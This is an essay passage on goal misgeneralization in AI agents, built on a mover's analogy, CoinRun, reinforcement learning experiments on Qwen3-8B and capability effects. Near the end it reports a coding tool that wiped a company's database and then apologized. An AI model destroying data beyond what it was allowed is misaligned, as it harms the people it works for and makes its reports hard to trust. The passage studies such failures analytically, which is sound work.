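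More varied training is better suited to correcting a wrong goal, because it includes situations where pursuing that goal lowers the score. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of training levels made a large difference. Similarly, a person who has moved house can make the trip to the new house until it becomes routine.

Training can also supply a missing method. Ran and colleagues chose 17 cases that a small model, Qwen3-8B, rarely solved and that reinforcement learning had failed to fix. They randomly assigned each case zero, one, two or four worked examples before another round of reinforcement learning, and did this twice. Across both runs, the model learned 16 of the 26 cases that had examples and none of the 8 that didn't.

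Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers made the model worse at judging whether the familiar formula applied in the cases it learned to solve. Among its remaining errors, the share that matched that formula rose from about 30% to 75%, partly because different cases remained unsolved. Also rewarding correct judgements made the model better at judging formulas in cases it hadn't trained on. So if we want a system to recognize when its routine doesn't apply, it probably helps to train that directly.

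Greater capability is the remedy with the least predictable effect. Ngo and colleagues explain why with an agent that plans using two learned models, one that predicts what each action will lead to and one that estimates how much reward the result will bring. Better predictions should reduce capability failures. But if the reward estimates are wrong in a consistent way, better predictions help the agent reach the wrong outcome more reliably. Similarly, if a driver has entered their old address and roadworks used to stop them half the time, a new map that always finds a way round will take them to the wrong house every time.

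Whether greater capability reduces slips depends on which capability improves. Norman observed that skilled people make more capture errors than beginners, so better driving could make the mover's problem worse. Getting better at keeping the destination in mind would make the error less common. The component Zhao added to planning agents wouldn't help, because it rejects impossible targets and the old house is reachable.

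### Expecting the system to notice

The comparison is most useful as a warning that an agent can be skilled and still have the wrong goal. As with the mover's careful driving, we can infer very little about whether an AI agent's goal is right from the quality of its code or planning, so we have to check the goal separately.

The comparison is misleading if it leads us to expect an AI system to catch its own error as the mover would. The mover turns round at the old house because they still intend to go home. A language model that has given the Fibonacci answer may never receive a sign that the answer was wrong. Even when a sign is available, it may have no effect, as with the model that rejected a formula and then used it.

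An apology isn't good evidence of a slip either. Hägele and colleagues cite a 2025 news report about an AI coding tool that wiped a company's database and then apologized for a "catastrophic failure". People who slip often apologize too, but they usually also correct the error. A language model can produce an apology because apologies commonly follow complaints in the text it learned from. To find out whether the tool had the right goal all along, we would need to return it to the same situation, with and without a reminder, and see what it does to the database.
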